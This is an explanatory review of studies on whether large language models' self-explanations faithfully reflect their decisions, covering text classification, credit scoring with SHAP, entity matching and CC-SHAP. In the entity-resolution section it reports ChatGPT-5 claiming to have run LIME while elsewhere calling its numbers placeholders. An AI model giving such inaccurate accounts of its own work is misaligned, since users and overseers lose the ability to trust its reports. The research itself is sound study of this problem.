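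In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B) and Meta's Llama 3 8B. The models sorted 200 food recall titles into six kinds of hazard and labelled 200 film review snippets as positive or negative. In a follow-up question, the researchers asked for the most important phrases, as many as the human annotators had marked. One reviewer wrote that there were hints that a film could be a blast, then added "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 labelled the snippet negative and quoted that last sentence.

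The evidence is easier to locate in the recall titles, which average 95 characters and identify the hazard in only one or two words, such as "salmonella". The film snippets average 344 characters and have up to six marked passages, and their verdicts often depend on tone.

Randl and colleagues compared the quoted phrases with three analytic methods. One was gradient times input. Another, AGrad, multiplies each attention weight in the model's last layer by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and averages over the layer's H attention heads:

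$$a_{jk} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{h,jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{h,jk}}$$

A_{h,jk} is the weight that head h gives to position k when it updates position j. The third method, IGrad, is the paper's own and estimates how the input vectors would have to change to produce a given change in the output.

To compare the quotations with the other attribution methods, the researchers gave each quoted token a score of 1 and every other token a score close to 0. For each text, they then computed Pearson's correlation between each pair of explanations, and they published the distributions of these correlations instead of averages.

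| Pair of explanations | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted phrases and human rationales | Positive | Varied, from exact matches to no overlap |
| Quoted phrases and gradient times input | Positive for all three models | None |
| Quoted phrases and AGrad | Positive for Llama 3 only | None |
| Quoted phrases and IGrad | No clear trend | None |
| Human rationales and gradient times input | Positive | None |

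The quoted phrases correlated with gradient times input only on the task where gradient times input also correlated with the human rationales. Randl and colleagues therefore suggest that the link is indirect. If a recall title contains the word "salmonella", the model's gradient is large there because the label depends on that word, and the model quotes it because it is an obvious choice. The quotation and the gradient can both pick out the right word even if the model didn't use whatever produced the gradient when it chose the quotation.

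This interpretation makes a prediction that a researcher could check. If the human rationale H accounts for the whole link between the self-explanation S and the gradient scores G, and the relationships are linear, then

$$r_{SG} = r_{SH}\,r_{HG}$$

For example, if the model's quotations correlate with human rationales at 0.7, and the rationales correlate with gradients at 0.4, a link through the rationales alone would produce a correlation of 0.28 between the quotations and the gradients. A clearly higher figure would mean that the quotations match the gradients in ways the human rationales can't explain. The 2024 paper doesn't make this calculation and infers the indirect link from the pattern across the two tasks.

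Randl and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the explanations may also account for part of the difference between the tasks. Suppose a text has ten tokens, the model quotes a phrase of five, and the attribution method gives all the credit to one word inside that phrase. The two explanations are compatible, but their correlation is only 0.33. Long quotations are more likely in film reviews than in recall titles, where the evidence is a word or two. This would weaken the correlation on films but wouldn't by itself reduce it to zero.

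The gradients themselves may also be unreliable. Gradients close to zero would have suggested that the output had stopped responding to small changes, but Randl and colleagues found that those of the two larger models were not close to zero. But a nonzero gradient can still miss most of an effect, as on Sarpong and Commey's curve.

### Agreement and masking tests

Randl and colleagues also masked a fifth of the tokens at a time, starting with either the most or the least important, and checked when the label changed. On the food recalls, the most faithful explanations across the three models were the quoted phrases, the human rationales and IGrad. Yet IGrad's scores had no clear correlation with the other two, while gradient times input correlated with them but was not among the most faithful. Agreement with the self-explanation was therefore a poor predictor of which method would do well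 on the masking test.

On the film reviews, human rationales and the models' own counterfactuals did best for the two larger models. The quoted phrases and the analytic methods performed about equally.

The results of these tests also depend on how each model responds to masked text. When every token in a recall title was masked, Gemma 2B answered "biological", the most common hazard in the set. Masking could therefore never change its answer for the 30% of titles it had already labelled "biological", however good the explanation. Gemma 7B called 92% of the masked titles "foreign bodies", while Llama 3 replied in 83% of cases that the text was missing. Gemma's mask was its token for unknown words and Llama's was a row of hash signs, so some of the difference between them may come from the masks.

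A quoted phrase also doesn't rank the tokens outside it. When Randl and colleagues mask the least important tokens first, they mask those outside the phrase in random order and leave the phrase until last. Quoted phrases and human rationales did better than the analytic methods on this test, but the researchers caution that they aren't necessarily more faithful. Gradient and attention methods often score punctuation highly, so under their rankings the test keeps punctuation and masks words that matter for the label.

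### Larger models and a third task

The journal version of the study, *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), extended the range of model sizes to between 1 and 70 billion parameters and added a third classification task. Like the preprint, which used two tasks, it concluded that self-explanations largely correlate with human judgement but don't fully and accurately follow the model's decision process. The paper describes the quoted phrases as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. The wider range of sizes makes it harder to blame the gap on small models alone, although the gap could still narrow as models grow.

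The counterfactuals changed more between the versions. In 2024, the rewritten film reviews reversed the label in 95% of cases for Gemma 7B and 94% for Llama 3, but only 39% for Gemma 2B. The best rate on food recalls was 41%. In the recalls, the models often identified the right word but failed to change the type of hazard. Gemma put "salmonella" in bold, and Llama replaced it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard.

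The 2025 paper deals with this by generating several candidates with more randomness, running each one through the model and keeping those that work. It also gives a formula for how many tries to expect. On average, this method was 16 times faster than SHAP. Unlike a quoted phrase, a counterfactual that passes the check is a true statement about the model's behaviour, but it may still overstate how much has to change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) that models' counterfactuals usually reverse the prediction but change more than necessary.

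### Scores for punctuation and formatting

Randl and colleagues left out relevance propagation because they knew of no implementation that properly handled residual connections, the paths that carry information around a transformer's layers. Brandl and Eberle (2024) included both relevance propagation and gradient times input in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*. They studied four open-weight models from the Llama and Mistral families on sentiment classification in English, Danish and Italian, on detecting signs of forced labour, and on checking claims against evidence.

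They measured how well the models' chosen words matched the human rationales with kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of words on which the two agree, including words that neither chose, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model each mark four words in a 20-word text and have two in common, they agree on 16 of the 20 words, or 80%. They would agree on 68% by chance, so kappa is only 0.375.

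How closely the models' explanations matched human rationales depended heavily on the task and the length of the text. The explanations differed more from the attribution methods. They mostly named content words, while the attribution methods tended to give high scores to structural and formatting tokens, such as line breaks and quotation marks, which a person would hardly mention when explaining why a review is negative.

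Some of the high attribution scores for formatting may be accurate rather than noise. A model that receives a review inside a prompt has to recognise where the review ends and that a one-word label should follow. The tokens that mark this structure can raise the score of every possible label. An attribution method that explains the score for "negative" will then correctly attribute part of that score to them, even though they do not favour "negative" over "positive".

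A contrastive attribution separates the two effects by explaining the difference between the scores of the competing labels:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial\,(z_{\text{neg}} - z_{\text{pos}})}{\partial x_i}$$

where z is the raw score from which the model computes a label's probability. Suppose a full stop contributes 2.0 to the score for "negative" and 1.9 to the score for "positive", while "Alas" contributes 0.8 and −0.4. If the method explains only the score for "negative", the full stop looks more than twice as important as "Alas". For the difference between the labels, the full stop gets 0.1 and "Alas" gets 1.2. Both results are correct, but only the second answers the question people usually have in mind.

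Attention scores can also mislead because earlier layers mix information from different positions. By the last layer, the vector at a full stop may contain information about the whole sentence before it. AGrad uses only the last layer's weights and doesn't trace them back to the input, so a high score for the full stop may reflect the words that came before it. Gradient times input doesn't have this problem because it scores the input tokens directly.

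The most direct way to test whether a model depends on formatting is to change it. If replacing the quotation marks around a review with dashes changes the label, the model depended on them, and a self-explanation that names only content words is incomplete. An auditor would want to know this, since a company's prompt could easily differ in such details. If the label never changes across many reviews, the high attribution scores for formatting do little to explain why one review was labeled positive and another negative.

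### Rationales before and after fine-tuning

Attribution methods have a clearer advantage in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024). The study compared the words that models named in response to prompts with those picked out by attention, by gradient times input and by saliency, which uses only the gradient's size. In one task, e-SNLI, models judge whether a premise supports or contradicts a hypothesis. In another, MedicalBios, they identify a person's medical occupation from a short biography.

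For the comparison with human rationales, each method selected as many words as the annotators had, so the F1 score used to measure the match equals the share of words in common. Choosing words at random gives 27% on e-SNLI and 22% on MedicalBios. On MedicalBios, the words the models chose when prompted scored 48% for Mistral-7B, 52% for Llama-2-7B and 59% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 41%, 41% and 39% for the best attribution method. On e-SNLI, the two approaches were within about two points of each other. GPT-4 Turbo could only be prompted because its weights are closed, and it scored 56% and 59% on the two datasets.

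These figures need careful interpretation because Fayyaz and colleagues gave the models the correct label and asked for words that supported it. A model was therefore justifying that label even when it would have chosen a different one. This helps explain why models could match human rationales reasonably well even on a task they performed badly, which surprised the researchers.

For the faithfulness test, Fayyaz and colleagues asked about the label the model had predicted and masked the words it named. This was uninformative on e-SNLI at first, because Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. For Mistral and Llama 2, masking every word of the input changed no labels, so no choice of words could have passed the test. They then fine-tuned the models on each task. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed after masking.

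| Task and model | Words the model named | Saliency | Gradient times input | Random words | Human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 16 | 50 | 41 | 27 | 50 |
| e-SNLI, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 33 | 47 | 46 | 27 | 50 |
| e-SNLI, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 22 | 45 | 46 | 28 | 51 |
| MedicalBios, original Mistral-7B | 19 | 30 | 28 | 6 | 44 |
| MedicalBios, original Llama-2-7B | 21 | 37 | 37 | 16 | 50 |
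| MedicalBios, original Llama-3-8B | 37 | 27 | 29 | 5 | 41 |

On e-SNLI, both gradient methods beat the prompted words by a wide margin. For Mistral and Llama 3, the prompted words did worse than random ones. Some of this may be because the models didn't follow instructions. They sometimes named too few words or words that were not in the text, which left fewer words to mask. Fine-tuning a model to produce labels may also make it worse at answering questions about them, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to the original models.

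MedicalBios is a better test of the original models because they already got 83% to 90% of the answers right. The gradient methods still did better for Mistral and Llama 2, but the words Llama 3 highlighted changed the label more often than the words the gradient methods chose, by at least eight points on about 100 biographies. After fine-tuning, gradient times input did better than Llama 3's highlights by less than three points, while saliency still trailed them by about a point. The ranking of the methods therefore depended on the model and on whether it was fine-tuned.

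### Do self-explanations work by imitating people?

Randl and colleagues argued in 2024 that whatever faithfulness self-explanations have comes from mimicking human judgement. For this to be true, the models' explanations must resemble human ones, and the words people choose as explanations must be the ones that influence the model.

Human rationales were among the most faithful explanations on both of Randl and colleagues' tasks. In Fayyaz and colleagues' results, masking the human rationale changed more labels than masking the words the model highlighted, in all six rows of the table. The annotators knew nothing about these models, yet they were better than the models at identifying the words that affected the labels. These results give no sign that the models had useful access to their own reasons.

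A self-explanation can resemble a human rationale without being faithful. After fine-tuning on e-SNLI, the words Llama 2 highlighted when prompted matched the human ones better than gradient times input did (51% against 46%), but masking them changed fewer labels (33% against 46%). The two comparisons are not fully comparable, because the first used the correct labels and a model with less fine-tuning. Average overlap can also hide which words are missing. In one example, the premise describes five children and the hypothesis describes ten, and the annotators marked the two numbers. GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten", which is only half right by overlap, but masking "ten" would be enough to remove the contradiction. Llama 3 named "children" and "playing" and missed both numbers.

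Researchers can separate imitation from self-knowledge only in cases where the two would produce different explanations. Wrong answers may help, because the human rationale for the correct label can't fully explain why the model chose another one. Brandl and Eberle asked for rationales on sentiment and forced labour only after correct answers, so their results for those tasks don't include wrong ones. Wrong answers aren't sufficient on their own, though. If a model calls the "Alas" review positive and quotes "blast", it may be reporting what drove the decision or choosing a positive word to fit the label. A person told that the label was positive would probably pick "blast" too.

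A fair test would therefore give the text and the model's label to a person or a different model and ask which words best explain the label. If masking those words changes the original model's answer as often as masking the words the original model chose, imitation is enough to account for the self-explanation's success.

Researchers could also use pairs of models that give the same label for different reasons. Suppose masking "Alas" changes one model's verdict, while the other's verdict changes only when the word "only" is masked. If the models explain themselves by imitation, both would quote the same phrase. If they have self-knowledge, masking the words a model quotes should affect its own verdict more than the other model's. Experiments with planted shortcuts go further by making the obvious evidence irrelevant to the decision.

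More recent models may have more self-knowledge than the small ones in these studies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and found that their self-explanations often helped other models predict their behaviour. This alone doesn't rule out that the models were imitating human explanations, since a humanlike explanation would also help predict a model that decides much as people do.

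## Stated feature effects compared with SHAP values on tables and records

Self-explanations are easier to compare with attribution scores on tables than on text, because a table is already divided into named fields. In a film review, a researcher has to decide what counts as one part of the input, and a quoted phrase rarely matches the tokens that an attribution method scores. A loan application has perhaps twenty fields, and the model can make a claim about each field that the attribution method scores. Most values are numbers, so both can also give a direction, for example that the predicted chance of repayment falls as debts rise.

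Each field has to be treated as a unit, though, because a language model splits "Age: 50" into several tokens. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) warn in *TabSHAP* that removing a single digit can produce "Age: 0", which may change the output for reasons unrelated to the importance of age. They remove the name and the value together. Other researchers keep the field and insert a value from another record, which tests how the model would respond to an applicant of a different age rather than one whose age is missing.

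### Why lenders need accurate reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require US lenders to tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Under the official interpretation, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) identifies two purposes behind this requirement. Lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct an error or improve their next application, so a plausible but unfaithful reason defeats both purposes.

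In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the law and the official interpretation remain in effect. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B but kept the notice requirement.

If a language model scored the applications, its self-explanations would be the cheapest source of reasons for these notices, but a lender would first need to know whether the explanations were true.

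### Bankruptcy, loans and licences

In December 2025, researchers at Khalifa University and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority published *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, which compares what models say about features with SHAP values. They used four open-weight models from 2024 with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- whether a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year (7,027 companies, of which 3.9% did)
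- whether a borrower would repay a loan (79,206 loans, of which 80.3% were repaid)
- whether a Hong Kong finance worker's licence would lapse within a month (23,001 workers, of whom 2.1% lost theirs)

The models first predicted a probability for each case from a prompt that listed the case's feature names and values and included no training examples.

The researchers then calculated approximate SHAP values for 250 cases per task. They averaged over only four random orders of adding the features, and filled in the features not yet added from five background records, each the centre of a cluster of similar cases. They estimated that this took about 440 model runs per loan and 1.32 million in total.

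The direction of each numeric feature's effect came from the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values across the 250 cases. The effect counted as positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral in between.

Finally, a separate prompt described the task, named one feature and asked whether the model thought its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. A second version of this prompt also asked for a brief reason. The table shows the number of features for which the model's answer matched the SHAP direction.

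| Model | Reason requested | Bankruptcy (of 20) | Loans (of 12) | Licences (of 15) | Average of the three percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | No | 10 | 8 | 5 | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | 13 | 8 | 6 | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 7 | 5 | 9 | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 6 | 7 | 8 | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No | 3 | 4 | 4 | 25.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 6 | 3 | 5 | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | No | 7 | 3 | 4 | 28.9% |
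| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Yes | 4 | 7 | 5 | 37.2% |

A model that picked one of the three answers at random would match 33% of the time. Only Gemma and Llama clearly exceeded that. On the bankruptcy task, Qwen and Mistral both called the effect of the feature that most influenced their own predictions positive, although its SHAP values fell steeply as the feature rose.

### How precise the percentages are

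Each percentage rests on only 12 to 20 features. For Gemma's best bankruptcy result, 13 of 20, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 0.65, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 43% to 82%. Random guessing would produce 13 or more matches only about 0.4% of the time, so Gemma probably did better than chance, but 20 features are too few to tell whether its true accuracy is nearly half or about four in five. The formula also assumes that the features are independent, but eight of the 20 bankruptcy features are calculated from total assets. One misunderstanding could therefore cause several errors, so the true uncertainty is larger.

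The benefit of asking for a reason is even less certain. The researchers call the improvement moderate but consistent. Across all models and tasks, matches rose from 69 to 78 out of 188, but agreement fell in four of the twelve model-task combinations, and Llama's total stayed at 21 of 47.

The 33% baseline may also be too low. If few features have a neutral effect, a model that never answers "neutral" and picks at random between the other two answers will match almost half the time. The researchers recommend adding measures that correct for chance agreement, such as kappa.

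Errors in the SHAP directions would lower agreement even if a model described its feature effects perfectly. With 250 cases, a feature with no real relationship to its SHAP values would still fall outside the neutral range by chance about 11% of the time. The correlation is also sensitive to extreme values, and one bankruptcy feature, operating profit divided by financial expenses, ranges from about −12 to over 4,100 even without the top and bottom 1% of companies. A feature that raises the prediction at both ends of its range and lowers it in the middle could count as neutral despite having a large effect. Because the models wrote their probabilities as text, the SHAP values may also be affected by the same rounding as ChatGPT's confidence figures in 2023.

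### General beliefs and explanations of a decision

The models stated each feature's effect without seeing a case. They were asked only what impact the feature would have on "the classification task", with no mention of their own predictions. A model could reasonably take this as a question about real companies. If it answered that high debts make bankruptcy more likely, it would be right, even if high debts made it less likely to predict bankruptcy.

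The study therefore compares the model's stated belief about a feature with its measured behaviour over many cases. This is useful to a bank that wants to know whether a model follows the credit policy it describes, but it doesn't test whether the model can explain a particular decision.

A stated feature effect and a SHAP value can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose a model's predicted chance of repayment falls as the ratio of debt to income rises, and the background records have an average ratio of 18%. For an applicant with a ratio of 10%, the SHAP value will usually be positive because the ratio is below average. "Debt lowers the chance of repayment" and "this applicant's debt ratio raised it" are then both true. A refusal notice needs the second kind of statement, which describes the feature's effect on the individual applicant's prediction.

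To test this, a researcher could show the model a record and the model's prediction for it, ask which fields raised or lowered the predicted probability, and compare the answers with the signs of that record's SHAP values. The 250 loans, with 12 numeric features each, would give 3,000 comparisons instead of 12, although comparisons from the same loan or the same feature would not be independent.

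Even a case-level match with SHAP might not be the right goal for a refusal notice. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. A self-explanation that cited high credit use would disagree with SHAP but might be more helpful to the applicant.

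The choice of background data also matters when SHAP values are used to explain a credit denial. One method in the official interpretation of Regulation B compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The 2025 study instead uses five background records that represent the whole dataset, so its SHAP values explain why a case differs from typical ones rather than why it fell short of approval.

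### Do models answer from the feature's name?

The researchers suggest that the models' answers reflect words in the feature names, such as "cash", "profit" or "liabilities", more than the relationships that drive their predictions. This is almost certain in this design, because the model is given only the feature's name and the task, so it must rely on the name's ordinary associations unless it has some knowledge of how it uses that feature.

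In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), language models only had to put another classifier's SHAP results into words, but they sometimes reversed the direction of a feature's effect. One such feature, in German credit data, was having no checking account, which counted in the applicant's favour although it sounds like a drawback. Across the datasets, 86% of these errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. Some errors seemed to come from the model's expectations about the feature, and others from its attempt to justify the outcome. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), models had to infer which features mattered most to a credit model without seeing the SHAP ranking, and their rankings generally matched it poorly.

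But names alone can't explain the disagreement in the 2025 study, because the prediction prompts contained the same names. If a name influenced the prediction and the stated effect in the same way, the two would agree.

The wording of the question may account for some of the errors. "Positive" could mean that a feature raises the probability of the positive class, which is bankruptcy, or that the feature is good for the company. A model that takes the second meaning will call the effect of high profits positive when its SHAP values are negative, as in the Qwen and Mistral examples. On the loan task the two meanings coincide, because the positive class is repayment, and agreement was higher there. When the prompt asked for a reason, agreement across the four models was 52% on the loan task and 38% on the other two tasks. When it didn't ask for one, the figures were 42% and 35%. These results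 are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it, since the numbers are small and the tasks differ in other ways.

To reduce the influence of feature names, the researchers propose replacing them with labels such as f₁ and f₂. This would reveal little with their original question, which asks the model for a feature's effect without showing it a case. The model would have no information about "f₇", so agreement would probably fall to chance whatever had caused the original errors.

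Renaming features also changes the model's predictions. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, removed the feature names and the task description from prompts on two public datasets and found that the accuracy of four models dropped substantially. In *TabLLM* (2022), removing or shuffling the column names also hurt performance, although shuffling the values hurt it more. SHAP values therefore have to be computed again after renaming, because a model that sees "f₁" and "f₂" classifies differently from one that sees "income" and "debt".

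A better test would swap the names of two features, so that the debt figures appear under "income" and the income figures under "debt", and ask the model after each prediction how each field affected that prediction. If the model's stated effects matched the swapped names but the recomputed SHAP directions matched the numbers, the names would be distorting its self-explanations. If both matched the names, the model would be describing its behaviour accurately, even if its predictions were poor.

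### The companion study of loans

The same group published a smaller study two months earlier, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025). It tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on loans from the lending platform LendingClub. The December study used the same loan data, so the two studies are not independent.

AlMarri and colleagues compared the language models with LightGBM, a standard model built from many decision trees. The area under the ROC curve, the probability that a repaid loan scores higher than a defaulted one, was 0.73 for LightGBM and between 0.61 and 0.67 for the language models. The models relied on many of the same features but weighted them differently. The lender's letter grade had the largest average SHAP value for all three language models. For LightGBM, the finer sub-grade had the largest, and the letter grade was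 tenth among the features listed. Higher interest rates lowered all three language models' predictions of repayment but raised LightGBM's.

This last result is a reason not to use LightGBM to judge a language model's self-explanations. A language model's explanation that high interest rates reduce the chance of repayment conflicts with LightGBM but correctly describes the language model's own predictions. The December study found a similar gap. On average, the SHAP directions of the language models and LightGBM matched for only 55% to 60% of features.

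The abstract of the October paper says that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, but the detailed comparison covers only two features. All three models wrote that a higher debt-to-income ratio would hurt the application. The SHAP values agreed for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's suggested that high ratios helped. For the sub-grade, all three models' statements matched their SHAP values. Five of the six comparisons therefore matched, but six are too few to support a general claim in either direction. The models also wrote a short explanation with every prediction, but the published comparison uses only their general statements about the two features, so it doesn't show whether the explanations of individual predictions agree with SHAP.

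### Deciding whether two records match

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (June 2026) fills some of these gaps. It tested two much more recent models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and ChatGPT-5, along with Llama-3.1-8B. The models compared pairs of records, such as two listings for a camera, and explained each decision in the same reply. The ten datasets covered products, restaurants and beers, and included three synthetic sets that the models couldn't have seen in training. In one of these, each record had 105 fields.

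The models scored either whole fields or single words, and rewrote the records in a way that should reverse the decision. The researchers tried a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with ten worked examples. They compared the results with three external methods built for matching records. LEMON is a version of LIME. CERTA copies values from a third record into one of the pair until the decision changes, and scores each field by how often changing it was necessary. MINUN looks for the shortest series of edits that reverses the decision.

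To score faithfulness, the researchers removed the top 10% of features according to each explanation, then the top 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and measured the model's F1 score each time:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP is the number of true matches the model finds, FP the number of false matches and FN the number of matches it misses. Faithfulness is the area under the resulting curve, so lower values are better. For example, a model that correctly classifies 50 matching and 50 non-matching pairs has an F1 of 1. If removing the top features makes it miss 40 of the matches and changes nothing else, F1 falls to 20/60, or 0.33.

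For the rewritten records, the measure was validity, the share of rewrites that really did reverse the decision.

| Measure | Self-explanations | External and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, single words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Validity, whole fields (higher is better) | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.82 to 1 |

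The external methods were significantly better than the self-explanations in every pairwise comparison, so newer models didn't close the gap, at least on this task. The smallest average gap in faithfulness was 0.048, between LEMON and ChatGPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, and the largest was 0.247, between CERTA and Llama with the plain prompt. ChatGPT-5 gave the most faithful scores of the three models, and Claude's rewrites were valid most often.

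Self-explanations also depended on the prompt. When the same model explained the same decision under two different prompts, the rank correlation between the two sets of field scores averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. A model's scores for whole fields were often almost uncorrelated with its average scores for the words in those fields.

The faithfulness measure compares the model's answers with the correct ones instead of with its original answers. If the original answer was wrong, removing the feature that caused it may correct the answer and raise F1, which counts against an explanation that found the true cause. F1 also ignores correctly rejected pairs, so a non-matching pair affects the score only if a deletion turns it into a false match. A model that matches records badly starts with a low F1, which makes its explanations look more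 faithful. Llama's F1 on the watches dataset was 0.59 before any deletion, compared with 0.96 for ChatGPT-5. It is therefore safer to compare explanations of the same model than explanations of different models.

The validity measure favours the external methods more directly. CERTA's rewrites had a perfect validity of 1 on every dataset because CERTA runs the model on each change and keeps those that reverse the decision, while the models had to write their rewrites without testing them. Discarding the rewrites that failed to reverse the decision, as Randl and colleagues did with their counterfactuals, would remove much of the models' disadvantage.

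The paper gives contradictory results on whether a model's scores match its rewrites. According to the text, the match was closest for Claude, but the printed averages for whole fields show the closest match for ChatGPT-5. In those averages, the fields ChatGPT-5 changed accounted for 72% to 78% of its total score, compared with 28% to 43% for Claude.

The researchers also asked each model how it had produced its scores. Unlike Claude, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formulas, but in several replies it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different methods for different records, including word similarity, SHAP and alphabetical distance. A model's account of its method is therefore no reason to trust its scores.

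### Self-explanations as a guide for the search

The hybrid method, called Ellmer, saves runs of the model by using self-explanations to decide where to look:

1. The model explains its decision under each of the three prompts.
2. Ellmer takes the top features from each explanation, which means half of the fields or five words, and keeps those that appear most often.
3. If the selected features carry less than half of the total score, it adds more.
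4. LEMON, CERTA or MINUN then alters only these features and measures how the model responds.

The final scores come from the model's measured behaviour, so a feature the model wrongly named can still score low. Leaving out a feature that mattered is the greater risk, because the search never tests features the model didn't name.

The hybrid version of CERTA was within 0.01 of the full method's faithfulness on average, and its rewrites were just as valid. Across all experiments, the full external methods had a small but statistically significant lead. The abstract reports a saving of up to a factor of ten, while the results section reports 10 to 100 times fewer tokens.

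The self-explanations were evidently good enough to narrow the search, even though their scores were not reliable on their own. It is harder to say how much they contributed, because many of the datasets have only three to eight fields per record, and a random half of the fields would often include an important one. Running the same search on randomly chosen fields would show how much of the saving depends on the self-explanations.

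## Free-text explanations compared by attributing the explanation itself

The 2023 model Mistral-7B-Instruct chose "Lobsters live in the mountains" when asked which of two sentences goes against common sense. It explained that lobsters are marine animals adapted to living in the ocean. A free-text explanation like this one has no word scores to compare with those of an attribution method.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by computing attributions twice. They first score how much each word of the question contributes to the answer, then how much it contributes to the text of the explanation. If the model is describing what it did, the same words should score highly both times. The comparison is easy to automate because nobody has to interpret the explanation, but for the same reason it can't show whether the explanation is true.

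### The first tests on T5

The idea goes back to Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020). They fine-tuned T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model, to write a label and a reason together. They used one dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, and two versions of a dataset of commonsense questions, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends.

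One test added random noise to T5's input vectors. Up to a certain noise level, the model kept answering "have fun" and giving a sensible reason. Above that level, both the answer and the reason broke down, and the reason became "a hamburger is a hamburger".

The other test used gradients to rank the input tokens by their importance for the label, and again by their importance for the reason. Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens in one ranking, retrained the model on the masked texts and measured how much the other output got worse. On all three datasets, masking the tokens that mattered most for the label hurt the reasons more than masking random tokens did, and masking the tokens that mattered most for the reason also hurt the labels more than random masking.

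This test is easy to pass, because answering the question and justifying the answer both require the words "hamburger" and "friends". Masking those words would damage both outputs even if the model produced them by separate processes. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the test as checking a property that is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

### How CC-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, objected that the T5 tests had loosely defined thresholds for success. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, gives each explanation a score between −1 and 1 and needs no retraining:

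1. Estimate the Shapley value of every input token for the model's answer.
2. Do the same for each token of the explanation.
3. For each output token, divide the input tokens' values by the sum of their sizes, so that every output token counts equally.
4. Average the results over the tokens of the answer, and separately over the tokens of the explanation.
5. Take the cosine similarity of the two averages.

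If φ is the Shapley value of input token j for output token t, and the output has T tokens, steps 3 and 4 are

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t$$

With A for the answer and E for the explanation, the score is

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^A\,c_j^E}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^E)^2}}$$

Suppose a question has three words, which contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer. The explanation has two words. The contributions to the first are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and those to the second are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, so the averages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The similarity is then

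$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.46}\,\sqrt{0.38}} = \frac{0.26}{0.418} \approx 0.62$$

The words' order of importance for the explanation is exactly the reverse of their order for the answer, so the rank correlation is −1. The cosine similarity is still 0.62. Cosine similarity can't fall below zero when all the contributions are positive, so it can suggest fair agreement even when the orderings are opposite.

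### Results for 11 models

Parcalabescu and Frank tested ten models from 2023 and the much older GPT-2 on five tasks, with 100 examples each. The tasks were sentence inference, spotting the sentence that defies common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, judging causes, and logical deduction. The table gives the average CC-SHAP score for explanations written after the answer. "Chat" marks versions trained to follow instructions.

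| Model | Inference | Common sense | Pronouns | Causes | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
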